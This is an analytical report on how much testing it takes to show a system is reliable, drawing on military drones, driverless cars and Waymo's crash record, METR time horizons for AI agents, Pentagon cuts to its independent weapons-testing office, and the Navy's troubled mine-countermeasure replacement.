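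Raising the small drone's average time between aborts from 3.11 hours to 23 by this kind of growth would have taken almost 800 times its existing testing with an exponent of 0.3, and 55 times with 0.5. Removing the four aborts that the test office traced to fuelling would have raised the average only to about 3.9 hours. No ordinary program of fixes would have met a deadline a year away. A new design might have done much better, because Duane's curve describes the slow removal of faults one by one.

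Hours of growth testing also don't count as proof, because the robot was changing during them. After the last fix, showing with 95 percent confidence that the robot meets the 20-hour requirement takes another 60 hours without a failure. A robot that just meets the requirement will pass that test one time in 20. Because the test comes last, it is the easiest step to drop when earlier work runs late.

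Fielding the robots can make their reliability grow much faster. If the army issues 1,000 of these robots after the first month and soldiers use each for 10 hours a month, they add 10,000 hours in a month. On the same curve, the average time between breakdowns would reach 40 hours, a level the test team alone would need more than eight years to reach. This is the main statistical argument for having the military learn by using machines. It holds only if soldiers report failures, the maker repairs robots already in the field, and the army tolerates a robot that starts out breaking down every 10 hours.

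### What a reward for the date does to the decision

Whether to field a system before its reliability is proven depends on how much harm a failure would cause and who would bear it. The following model illustrates this with invented numbers.

An official has to decide whether to field a system with reliability R. Compared with keeping the old equipment, the army gains V if the system works and loses L if it fails. Fielding it therefore gains the army RV − (1 − R)L on average, which is positive when R is greater than L/(V + L). If V = 1 and L = 9, the system should be at least 90 percent reliable.

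Suppose the official also receives a bonus, B, for fielding the system by the target date, whether or not it works. The bonus could be a promotion or a budget renewed for another year. The official now gains from fielding the system when R is greater than (L − B)/(V + L). With B = 2, the threshold falls from 90 to 70 percent. If the system is 80 percent reliable, the official gains 1 on average, while the army loses 1.

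The bonus also reduces how much testing the official has reason to ask for. Showing 90 percent reliability at 95 percent confidence takes 29 trials without a failure, but showing 70 percent takes only nine. An official who wants the bonus can sincerely consider nine trials sufficient and doesn't need to hide any test results.

This version assumes that the official feels the army's whole loss. If the official feels only a third of it, the threshold is 75 percent without the bonus and 25 percent with it. The bonus matters most where decision-makers are far from the people who use the equipment.

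Sometimes the lower threshold is correct. When delay leads to deaths, part of B is a real benefit to the army, and only the part that exceeds the actual harm from delay causes a problem. The loss, L, is also smaller if soldiers keep their old equipment. If L = 1, which is roughly the case for a cheap attack drone, the army should field a system that works just over half the time.

Paying the bonus only when the system works in use raises the threshold to just L/(V + B + L), or 75 percent. Paying it only after the system has passed a test at the 90 percent level would remove most of the distortion. The official would then want the system to be tested, but would also want the test to be easy.

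The model fits some targets better than others. Congress attached no penalty to the one-third goal of 2000, so its B was close to zero for most officials, but a Drone Dominance company loses a fifth of the price of each late drone. We can't use the model to estimate B for Future Combat Systems, because careers and momentum can't be valued in dollars.

### Driverless cars

Showing that a system is reliable takes much more testing when failures are both rare and deadly. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study by Kalra and Paddock at the research institute RAND, calculates how far driverless cars would have to drive to prove that they are as safe as human drivers. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Under the zero-failure rule, applied mile by mile, the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25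 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

Because even a very safe car will eventually be in a fatal crash, they also calculated how far cars would have to drive if failures do happen:

| What the developer wants to show, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than people's, with no failures at all | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
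| A rate equal to people's, measured to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% lower than people's, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The mileage in the last row rises steeply as the death rates of autonomous cars and human drivers get closer, because halving the difference between them roughly quadruples the distance required. Showing that the cars had 5 percent fewer deaths per mile would take 215 billion miles. The human rate that the cars must beat also changes over time, and it fell by more than a third between 1994 and 2013, partly because vehicles improved.

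Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers can't prove autonomous vehicles safe by test-driving them before release. They recommended other methods, such as simulation and limited pilot programs, along with regulations that officials revise as evidence comes in. Another RAND publication, *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives*, argues for wider use because the cars would cover more miles and improve faster.

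Ten years later there is a real record to look at. Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It compares its crashes with those of people driving in the same cities:

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | People, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
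| Any airbag deployed | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

For injuries, this distance is far more than Kalra and Paddock said was needed. Waymo had about three crashes with a serious injury or death, while human drivers would have had about 58, a difference too large to be due to chance.

Waymo did this analysis itself, and it raised the human crash rate to account for the 32 percent of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without that correction, its cars would still have had about 74 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers. In an independent study, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety examined about 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 68 percent fewer police-reportable crashes overall, but a higher rate than human drivers had in Austin, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less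 Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). Waymo's own figures through June 2026 show 84 percent fewer injury crashes in Austin. The two studies count different crashes in different years, so Waymo may have improved in Austin, or the results may differ because of what each study counted.

Waymo's record is still thin for deaths alone. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over the same 271 million miles. Waymo's published table combines deaths with serious injuries. Even with no deaths, the distance would fall just short of the 275 million miles in the zero-failure test, and a single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million. The national rate is also the wrong comparison for a taxi on city streets. Quartz (2026) notes that Waymo's cars use only urban roads the company has mapped in advance, and the human rates in Waymo's table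 leave out freeways.

Both RAND arguments have held up fairly well. Nobody proved the cars safe before release, and wide use then produced the evidence quickly. Waymo's fleet drove about 50 million miles between the end of March and the end of June 2026, more than twice what the hypothetical fleet of 100 cars would drive in a year. But the early passengers and everyone else on those streets were exposed to the risk before anyone knew how safe the cars were. A target for the number of driverless cars on the road by a given date would have exposed more people to that risk while the evidence was still weak.

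### AI agents

AI agents, programs that use a computer to carry out tasks by themselves, can complete trials much faster than a car can. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025), at the testing organisation METR, introduced a popular way to measure agents' abilities. They timed skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's 50 percent time horizon is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts.

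METR fits a curve to each model's results that shows the chance of success falling as tasks get longer. It can also use the curve to estimate horizons for other success rates. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50 percent horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025, but its 80 percent horizon was 25 minutes, as tdo (2025) noted at the time in *tdko's Shortform*. If the same curve held at higher success rates, its 90 percent horizon would have been about 9 minutes and its 99 percent horizon about half a minute.

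It is hard to estimate the length of task that an AI system can complete 99 percent of the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR doesn't publish these 99 percent horizons because it would need many more tasks, including very short ones, and because a few broken tasks could distort the result. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, so the fitted curve relating task length to success can't be the right shape over that range.

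Models have improved greatly since GPT-5, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Long tasks are scarce, which makes estimates for the best models less certain. METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). The trend in time horizons is more certain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent.

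The 80 percent horizon is more relevant than the 50 percent one to someone deciding whether to depend on an agent, but an 80 percent success rate is still too low for many jobs. The 80 percent horizon also depends more on how analysts calculate it. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), errors in the human completion times probably make 80 percent horizons look shorter than they are.

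An agent with a 50 percent success rate may succeed every time on some tasks and fail every time on others. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR runs each task six times, but six runs of a task that the agent can't do amount to one trial. An office that wants to show 99 percent reliability would need about 299 different tasks of the kind it handles and a way to check every answer, which would cost much more than the computing time.

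Agents perform worse on real work than on benchmarks. OpenAI measured its own agents in *Research acceleration* (2026). According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (2026), they completed, without help, 46 percent of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs finished models.

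Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared company data like these with horizons projected from benchmark scores. One projection gave an 80 percent horizon of 26.7 hours. He calculates that this is 133 times the figure for real work at OpenAI, which implies a horizon of about 12 minutes there. Part of the gap may come from tasks that nobody could have completed. If a fifth of the requests in an office are impossible, an agent can reach 80 percent only by completing all the others. Real work is also messier than METR's tasks, which are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks.

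A 12-hour horizon suggests that agents will often complete jobs that take a person a day, but someone still has to find out which ones. An agency with a target for AI use might conclude that agents can safely take over any such job, which the evidence doesn't support.

### When the conditions or the software change

A reliability figure applies only to a particular system in particular conditions. Both restrictions cause more trouble for a machine-learning system than for a gun or a pump.

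Such a system learns its behaviour from training examples, so engineers have no set of written rules they can read to see which situations it will handle. It tends to work well on inputs that resemble its training data. On unfamiliar inputs it may work well, or it may report high confidence in a mistake that no person would make. Engineers can often calculate how another ten degrees of heat will affect a mechanical part, but testing vehicle-recognition software on video of snowy conditions may be the only way to find out how well it works in them.

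An agent's overall success rate can change when its mix of work changes, even if the agent and each kind of task stay the same. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 percent of one kind of task and 25 percent of another. An agent with those rates would succeed 52 percent of the time if its work were evenly divided between the two. If the harder kind later made up four-fifths of the work, its success rate would fall to 36 percent.

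Software updates can invalidate earlier tests. Replacing a pump's motor doesn't affect its valves much, so earlier tests of the valves still count, but retraining a neural network can change its response to any input, including those it used to handle correctly. Strictly speaking, the count of flawless trials then restarts at zero. If a company updates a drone's software every month and the army can fly 100 test missions a month, a flawless record can show at most about 97 percent reliability for any one version, at 95 percent confidence. Showing 99 percent would take 299 flawless missions, and by then the first version would be two updates old.

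Starting the evidence from zero after every update would be too strict, because most updates fix more than they break and developers can rerun old tests to catch many of the mistakes. Waymo's 271 million miles span many versions of its software. Because injury rates stayed low across those versions, the record is evidence that Waymo's way of checking new software works, which is arguably more useful than proof about one version that will soon be obsolete. A developer earns this trust by checking every release before using it widely. If it starts skipping checks to meet a deadline, people can no longer infer much about the next version from the old record.

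## How independent testing is cut back when speed is the goal

A developer that skips checks to meet a deadline may be slow to tell its customers. The US armed forces guard against this by having people outside a weapons program run or review its most important tests. In May 2025 the Pentagon began cutting back part of this outside review while trying to field weapons faster.

### The usual order of tests

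Weapons normally go through three kinds of test, which GAO describes in a December 2025 report on testing policy. In developmental tests, contractors and government engineers look for faults in the design. In operational tests, typical users try the equipment. Live-fire tests show whether a system survives enemy weapons and whether its own weapons destroy their targets.

In a major program, soldiers usually do the main operational test with machines from low-rate production. Federal law bars the program from going beyond low-rate production until the test is complete, so that a bad design affects only a few machines.

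Each military service has its own testers, but the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E) must approve the operational test plan of every major program. After the test, it tells Congress and the Secretary of Defense whether the test was adequate and how the weapon performed. In fiscal 2025, DOT&E refused one test plan and one broader test strategy because there weren't enough resources to check the simulations the testers would rely on. It can't veto a purchase, so the Pentagon can go ahead after a bad report, as it did with the first batch of Future Combat Systems equipment.

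### Ways to shorten the sequence

A program in a hurry can save time in several ways, most of them legal:

- It can start production before testing ends, as the Army planned to do in Future Combat Systems.
- It can hand equipment to units before the operational test, which the Pentagon calls early fielding.
- Testers can try a version that differs from the one soldiers will receive, or simulate conditions that would take too long to create on a range.
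- A test plan can leave things out. The operational test office often approves such plans with conditions attached, for example when they don't cover arctic or tropical climates.
- The Secretary of Defense can waive full live-fire testing that would be unreasonably expensive and impractical, but has to certify this to Congress.
- The program can use the middle tier of acquisition, where some of the rules for major programs don't apply.

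In fiscal 2025 DOT&E judged the testing of 26 systems and found it adequate for 16, partly adequate for six and inadequate for four. Its reasons for the lower ratings included that some systems were fielded early without an operational test and that some test equipment didn't match what units would get. In 10 of the 28 system reports it published that year, the office could not judge at least one aspect of performance because early fielding and early tests had produced too little data.

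The proportions of adequate and inadequate tests were similar over the previous nine years. Incomplete testing was therefore a normal part of American weapons buying well before the 2025 cuts.

### The middle tier

The middle tier has one path for rapid prototyping and another for rapid fielding. Congress excluded programs on both paths from the legal category of major programs, however much they cost. A weapon normally falls into that category if its research and development will cost more than $1 billion or its procurement more than $4.5 billion. The operational test office must approve the test plans of major programs, but a middle-tier weapon can exceed both limits without needing that approval. The office may still choose to oversee it.

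The Pentagon plans to spend at least $49 billion on 23 of the largest middle-tier programs, according to GAO's July 2026 annual assessment. Seven programs of major size began using the middle-tier pathway in the latest year.

GAO's main criticism is that many programs start too early. Between 2018 and 2025, 18 of 40 programs entered the route with immature technologies, meaning those at technology readiness level (TRL) 6 or lower, or TRL 5 or lower for satellites, which are hard to test in space. Some technologies were only at TRL 3 or 4. GAO counts eight programs as still on the route, apparently those among the 18 that haven't finished, and seven of them still have immature technologies.

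The Navy's hypersonic anti-ship missile program left the middle tier early without delivering any capability, and the Pentagon cancelled it. The Air Force used the middle tier to start replacing the B-52 bomber's engines and now expects the first usable aircraft 14 years after the program began.

Eleven programs began without a list of the technologies they depended on. One was the XM30, an infantry combat vehicle formerly called the Optionally Manned Fighting Vehicle. The Army put it on the middle tier in 2018 but took seven years to identify its critical technologies, several of which turned out to be immature.

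### Why mature technology might be faster

GAO argues that a program saves time by waiting for its technologies to mature, because a program that needs several new technologies has to wait for the slowest. If a vehicle needs four new technologies, and each has an independent 80 percent chance of being ready on time, the chance that all four are ready is only 41 percent (0.8⁴). If the designers leave two for a later version, the chance that both remaining technologies are ready is 64 percent.

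GAO found that leading companies remove any technology that won't be at about technology readiness level (TRL) 7 when product development begins. Their first version is a "minimum viable product", with just enough features to be worth using, and they add to it later. Of the 23 middle-tier programs, 14 had no plans for such a version.

The evidence from weapons programs also supports this, but isn't conclusive. GAO cites the F-15EX as a success. It entered the rapid fielding path with its critical technologies at TRL 7 or higher and reached full-rate production within five years. But the F-15EX is a new version of a fighter the Air Force has flown since the 1970s, so it was easier to develop than most weapons. The programs that started with immature technologies may have taken longer partly because their work was harder.

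The Pentagon's record also supports GAO's argument. In 2019, GAO found that major programs expected to take about 10 years on average to deliver a first capability. The Pentagon rewrote its buying policies in January 2020 to emphasise speed. That 10-year average has now risen to more than 12 years. The mix of programs has changed, and other things also slow them down, but the emphasis on speed has not made them faster.

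GAO recommended that the Pentagon require middle-tier programs to start with mature technologies or develop immature ones separately, and the Pentagon agreed. Under the existing policy, which is vague, the middle tier isn't for programs that mainly develop technology, but programs may use it to mature a capability. GAO acknowledges that many programs use the middle tier because they have no other good way to mature a new technology. The rule will therefore help only if the Pentagon pays for that work elsewhere.

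Even then, it would not replace operational testing, because a readiness level doesn't measure reliability.

### Cuts to the operational test office

On May 27, 2025, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth ordered the operational test office to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military staff, according to the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025). Within seven days, civilians losing their posts had to receive notice and contractors had to stop working for the office.

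The office had 126 authorised civilian posts, 106 of them filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns*. By January 2026 it was back up to 45 posts, but the recovery was uneven. According to GAO, the land warfare group fell from 19 posts to four and had regained only one, while the cyber group fell from 10 to five and had recovered to nine.

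The list of programs that the office oversees also shrank, from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, after staying between 237 and 266 for four years. Not all of the drop reflects the cuts. Military Times (2026) reports that some programs had finished testing, ended or merged with others on the list. The office decided that other programs no longer needed oversight.

Even with the shorter list, each person had more work. The office had about two programs for each authorised civilian post before the cuts, nearly six when it was down to 30 posts, and almost four after the partial recovery. Action officers, who assess individual programs, told GAO they had received extra programs, programs outside their expertise, or both. Military Times mentions gaps in electronic warfare in particular, which includes jamming drones.

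When contractor support ended suddenly, action officers lost proper access to the office's test data, which the Institute for Defense Analyses kept, for about two months. The office also lost some of the secure rooms where staff can work on classified programs.

Hegseth's order also eliminated the posts of the office's deputy directors, who had been senior executives roughly equal in rank to a two-star general. Lower-ranking action officers took on the deputies' duties alongside their own, and they may find it harder to tell a general that a weapon isn't ready.

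Oversight of the middle tier remained limited, although Congress gave the office $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to expand this work. In February 2026, the office's list included 15 of the roughly 110 middle-tier efforts. Many of the efforts may be too small to need its attention. But GAO reviewed 23 large programs, and at least eight of those were missing from the list, unless the office counted related efforts together.

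Action officers told GAO they were worried that the services could use the middle tier to avoid operational and live-fire tests, though GAO's summary doesn't name a program that did so. GAO made no formal recommendation about the office, but suggested that Congress consider whether the law should explicitly require oversight of middle-tier programs.

### The Pentagon's reasons

Hegseth justified the cuts by citing an internal review that had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" in the office. He said these functions interfered with the rapid deployment of good systems, and he expected the cuts to save more than $300 million a year. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the decision would return the office to its legally required role and empower the services, DefenseScoop reported.

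The cuts may have had another motive. Unnamed sources cited in *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon* (Albon, 2025) said the office's plans to oversee testing of Golden Dome, a proposed national missile defence system, had partly triggered them.

The savings of $300 million a year are small next to the spending that the office reviews. They equal 0.02 percent of the $1.5 trillion budget the Pentagon proposed for 2027. Better testing would pay for itself if it prevented one bad $3 billion purchase in a decade.

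The charge of redundancy has more merit, because the services already test their own weapons. GAO found that the changes had streamlined some processes. But an independent office is meant to duplicate some of the services' testing, because the Army's testers work for the same service that wants to field the weapon, while the operational test office answers to the Secretary and to Congress.

In November 2025, Hegseth announced a wider reform of weapons buying. "Speed to delivery is now our organizing principle," he said in a speech quoted by Military Times. He put groups of related programs under "portfolio acquisition executives", who can shift money between the programs in their group. The Department of Defense's *Acquisition Transformation Strategy* promises investment in test ranges, equipment and people, but one of its headings is "Reduce Test Oversight".

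Hegseth argued that the Pentagon should "increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk". Acquisition risk is the chance that a program wastes money or fails. Operational risk is the chance that troops lose a fight, for instance because they don't have the weapon they need. As with fielding drones early, the trade makes the most sense when soldiers keep their old weapons. If they have to give them up, an undiscovered fault in the new weapon becomes an operational risk too.

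Hegseth also said that the Pentagon would be open to buying an "85% solution" and improving it over time, according to Steptoe's *The Pentagon Is Overhauling the Defense Acquisitions Process*. The phrase could mean a drone with 85 percent of the planned features, all of which work, which is close to what GAO recommends. It could also mean a drone that has every feature but completes only 85 percent of its missions, which would depart from that recommendation.

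GAO and Hegseth both want users to get early versions of systems, with regular improvements afterwards. GAO has criticised the Pentagon's testing as too slow and too late, and in December 2025 it made 13 recommendations, including that testers take part from the start of a program. The Pentagon fully agreed with seven and partly with five. But testers who join early have to attend more meetings and review more designs, which is difficult for an office that has lost most of its staff.

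GAO and the Pentagon disagree about what causes delay. GAO says testing often gets blamed for problems that began with unrealistic plans, because testing is where they become visible. If GAO is right, removing testers will do little to speed up a program whose technology doesn't work yet. The Pentagon doesn't address this argument in its reasons for the cuts, but it does address it by agreeing to require mature technologies in the middle tier.

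Carroll Quade, whom Hegseth put in charge of the office in the May 2025 memo, supports the reform. He wrote in the office's March 2026 report that testers should greatly reduce the separation between contractor, developmental and operational tests. Combining them could shorten testing by months, but testers would have to keep developers' results separate from soldiers', because the two differed so much for the Future Combat Systems small drone.

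### What the cuts have done so far

The office clearly has fewer people, oversees fewer programs and has lost expertise. It is much less certain whether defective weapons have reached troops as a result. Action officers told GAO that the cuts increase the risk of "undocumented operational shortfalls", weaknesses that nobody has recorded and users therefore don't know about. Two Democratic lawmakers presented this as GAO's own finding in an August 2026 letter to Hegseth (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026). The officers' warning is better evidence of what the staff fear than of what has happened. They know the work well, but they also have an interest in getting their colleagues back. Military Times notes that GAO did not confirm any case of a fielded system with an undetected problem.

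The office's own results from fiscal 2025 look worse than usual in two respects:

| Systems that the office judged fully | Fiscal 2016–2024 | Fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Effective in their missions | 89 of 167 (53%) | 4 of 11 (36%) |
| Suitable for use (reliable, safe and so on) | 77 of 159 (48%) | 3 of 13 (23%) |
| Able to survive enemy action | 40 of 132 (30%) | 6 of 12 (50%) |

These figures don't show that the cuts did harm. If the long-run rates still applied, chance alone would produce four or fewer effective systems out of 11 about one time in five, and three or fewer suitable systems out of 13 about one time in 17. The office also judges different weapons each year. Fiscal 2025 ended four months after Hegseth's order, and most of the weapons were designed long before it.

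Over nine years, the office found that about half the systems it judged were not fully suitable for use, so some of the programs that left its list in 2025 probably have similar problems. This matters less for programs that had ended or finished testing. The services' own testers may find and report these problems, but nobody outside the services will check whether they do.

Testing has also become harder for the public to check. By July 31, 2026, the office had removed all its unclassified annual reports from its public website. Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) says readers now need a Pentagon access card to see them. An official said adversaries could use AI tools to turn the reports into detailed profiles of American weaknesses. That concern is reasonable for future reports, but adversaries have had years to download the old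 ones.

The published findings don't show a link between the cuts and poor performance in autonomous systems. GAO's summary of its audit doesn't identify an autonomous system that reached troops with a fault because the office was short of staff. The office was still covering such systems in its fiscal 2025 report, which has entries on several uncrewed aircraft, including the Navy's MQ-25 tanker and MQ-4C patrol aircraft and the Army's air-launched drones.

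The clearest example of reduced oversight is the Army's XM7, an ordinary rifle in a rapid-fielding program. According to Defense-Aerospace's *Pentagon Restructures Testing Office and Oversight List, Prompting Questions Over XM7 Testing*, the Pentagon testing office's new list includes the XM7 for live-fire oversight but no longer for oversight of operational testing. The Army can still run its own trials, but a weapon on a fast route can lose outside review of them. That review probably matters more for drones than for rifles, because soldiers will quickly notice if a rifle jams, while a fault in a drone's software may appear only in unusual conditions.

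### Speed without a number

The cuts to independent testing can't be attributed to deployment targets without further evidence, because a general drive for speed is not a deployment target. Hegseth's order limits the test office's staff but doesn't set how many weapons the services must field or by when. The middle tier has a five-year limit but no required quantity, and it covers satellites and missiles as well as drones.

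Deployment targets and cuts to independent testing can reinforce each other, even if the Pentagon made the cuts for a different reason. A target of 200,000 drones by 2027 gives officials a reason to keep deliveries on schedule. An independent tester can slow deliveries by refusing a weak test plan or telling Congress about a failure. With fewer testers, officials who want to meet the deadline face less resistance.

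Hegseth cut the Pentagon's testing office in May 2025 and ordered drones for every squad that summer. The timing suggests the two may be connected, but he doesn't mention drones in his memo on the cuts, and he could have wanted both because he thought the Pentagon was too slow.

Records of individual decisions would be better evidence. They might show, for example, that a service chose the middle tier for a drone because a full operational test would have made the service miss its quota. In their letter, the lawmakers asked the Pentagon how it decides which programs to remove from the oversight list, and whether the services or defence companies took part in the 2025 removals. The answers could show whether delivery dates affected those decisions.

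The reform may also create new targets. The Pentagon's strategy calls for "portfolio scorecards" for programs, and portfolio executives can move money toward programs based on performance or schedule. If the scorecards record months to delivery but not hours between failures, a program could lose funding because its manager asked for another round of tests.

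## How people come to rely on a system once it is fielded

A weapon that has passed too few tests does little harm while it is in storage, or while soldiers still have the old equipment. It becomes dangerous when nobody can do the job without it, or when the people supervising it stop checking. Organisations become dependent on a system by getting rid of the alternatives, but a person can become dependent while the alternatives still exist, by trusting the system too much.

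### Giving up the alternatives

Keeping an old system alongside its replacement is expensive because the old one still needs crews, spare parts and training. Once the new system has arrived, that spending looks like waste. Cutting it saves a known sum every year, while the loss comes only if the new system fails when it is needed.

Crew size is often one of the first things organizations cut to save money. GAO found in 2017 that the US Navy had reduced the crews of many ships in the 2000s without adequate analysis, and that maintenance had probably suffered. A small crew may run an automated ship well on a normal day but have nobody to spare when the automation breaks.

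People can lose skills even if they all keep their jobs. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that automation takes over the routine work and leaves people the emergencies, for which they then get less practice. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of four Polish clinics where doctors had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. In procedures without AI, doctors found a precancerous growth in 28.4 percent of patients before the clinics introduced it and in 22.4 percent afterwards. The study was not randomised, so differences between the patients may explain some of the fall.

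### The minehunter that kept breaking down

The US Navy's search for a robot minehunter shows how an organisation loses its fallback. Mines are cheap and can cripple a warship. *The Mine Gap* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2026) opens with one that tore a hole in the frigate Samuel B. Roberts in the Persian Gulf in 1988. The Navy traditionally hunted mines with small wooden ships that entered the minefield, and it wanted to send machines instead.

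The Navy started the Remote Minehunting System in 1993. A diesel-powered vehicle, running mostly underwater and partly by itself, would tow a sonar while its mother ship stayed at a distance. The Navy required an average of 75 hours between failures serious enough to end a mission. But according to a 2011 program briefing published by NDIA, a defence industry association, the original design lacked "sound system engineering", including a thorough analysis of how the vehicle might fail.

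The Navy suspended the operational test of the Remote Mine-hunting System (RMS) in 2007. It cancelled another in 2008 because the system was still too unreliable to start, according to *AN/WLD-1(V)1 Remote Mine-hunting System (RMS)*, by the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E). The Pentagon ordered a reliability growth program in 2010 and declared it a success in 2013, but DOT&E disagreed. In an August 2015 memo, which two senators cited to the Navy, DOT&E's director wrote that reliability had "plateaued nearly a decade ago" (USNI News, 2015).

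| What was tested | Source of the figure | Hours between mission failures (75 required) |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle, version 4.2, to June 2013 | Department of Defense | 213.7 |
| Vehicle, version 4.2, to fiscal 2014 | DOT&E | 31.3 |
| Vehicle, version 6.0, late 2014 | DOT&E | 34.6 |
| Whole system, two runs in 2015 | Navy officials, in USNI News | 39 |
| Whole system, April–August 2015 | DOT&E, in Defense Daily | 15.6 |

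Chance is unlikely to explain the large gap between the two figures for version 4.2. The program's figure implies four failures in its 855-hour test, whereas a vehicle averaging 31.3 hours between failures would have had about 27. The testers probably counted failures differently or worked in different conditions.

In the 2015 trials the system failed 17 times in about 265 hours. A system that met the requirement would have failed three or four times. Six times, the crew couldn't get the vehicle back aboard, and a support craft had to tow it to port. If failures came at a steady rate, the system had about a 22 percent chance of working for 24 hours without one, compared with 73 percent for a system that just met the requirement.

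In February 2016 the Navy decided to buy no more of the vehicles, although their maker, Lockheed Martin, still called them the most advanced answer to the Navy's needs (USNI News, 2016). The Navy then cancelled the system and planned to tow the sonar with an uncrewed boat instead (DOT&E). Testing had worked as it should, and no fleet came to depend on the system. But the Navy had spent more than 20 years on it, and its minesweepers had aged in the meantime.

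### Retiring the minesweepers

The uncrewed boat became part of a package of equipment for the littoral combat ship, a small warship for coastal waters. The ship is aluminium and has to stay outside the minefield while its boats and helicopters go in. Defense Daily's *DoD IG* reports that in 2018, long before the package was complete, the Pentagon's inspector general found that the Navy had improperly declared three of its mine systems operational.

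The test record of the main parts comes largely from DOT&E, with additions from Military Times (2026) and Naval News' *Unproven Littoral Combat Ships are replacing retired MCM ships in Bahrain*:

| Equipment | Job | What testers or officials found |
|---|---|---|
| Laser on a helicopter | Find mines in shallow water | Low reliability before fielding; needs fairly clear water |
| Mine destroyer on a helicopter | Identify and blow up mines | Low reliability before fielding; in 2016, unable to destroy most mine types the Navy expected |
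| Uncrewed boat with sonar | Find mines | Resolution too low to identify particular threats, according to a Navy official |
| Uncrewed boat with sweep gear | Set off mines by imitating a ship's sound and magnetism | Ready for use 29 percent of the time in its 2022 test report; "not operationally suitable" |

The Navy put both helicopter systems into service in fiscal 2016 without an initial operational test. It later gave DOT&E some data from the fleet, but too little to judge whether the package as a whole works. The Navy's program office has said it doesn't intend to carry out the evaluations that would determine this.

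To prevent a gap in capability, Congress had barred the Navy from retiring its crewed Avenger-class minesweepers until the Navy Secretary certified that the replacement was equivalent and the director of the test office agreed (Fabey, 2024, *US Navy is close to getting waivers for new countermine platforms*). In a May 2024 speech, Navy official David Chase said the Navy was weeks away from getting the restriction lifted, but conceded that the new equipment had "some limitations" and further shortfalls.

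The certification came in June 2025, a month after Hegseth cut the test office's staff. It applied only to the Middle East and counted the new ships together with the Navy's other mine-clearing units, so the Secretary didn't have to claim that the ships alone matched the Avengers. In its account of the certification, DOT&E didn't state whether its director concurred, and it described the package's effectiveness as impossible to determine.

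The U.S. Navy retired the last of its four minesweepers in Bahrain that September, after more than 30 years of service. It had planned to replace them with four littoral combat ships, and three had arrived. Four Avenger-class minesweepers remained in Japan.

The new ships have weak points that a wooden minesweeper doesn't. If the crane that lowers the uncrewed boats breaks, no boat can leave the ship. In one test, a boat's tow bracket snapped and the boat drifted until another ship rushed to fetch it. Naval News reports that each mission takes about six hours to prepare. Military Times reports that sailors had trouble repairing the sweep gear without outside experts, so the Navy depends on people who may be thousands of miles away.

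Former minesweeper officers disagree about how much this matters. Anthony Cowden, a retired captain, told Military Times that the Navy could declare a system operational even if it swept only 10 percent as well as the old one. Mike Sparks, who commanded one of the retired ships, once criticized the new package but now expects it to succeed. He remembered similar doubts about his own minesweeper, which his crew had used successfully in Iraqi rivers it wasn't designed for.

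### The Strait of Hormuz

The Navy needed the replacement within six months. War with Iran began in February 2026, and by early April Iran was laying mines in the Strait of Hormuz, a narrow passage that had carried about a fifth of the world's oil and gas. In mid-March, one of the three littoral combat ships was in the Indian Ocean, the other two were in Singapore, and the retired minesweepers were arriving in Philadelphia. A Navy official told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the littoral combat ship was the service's "current primary surface platform" for clearing mines.

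Admiral Daryl Caudle, the head of the Navy, called the minesweeping package "very, very good" when everything on it works, according to Navy Times' *Minesweeping technology in the Middle East is 'a very good package'* (2026). He also said that purpose-built ships, such as the Avengers, were the best solution. The other options he listed included the minesweepers in Japan, the 28 remaining helicopters of an old model, explosives specialists and America's allies.

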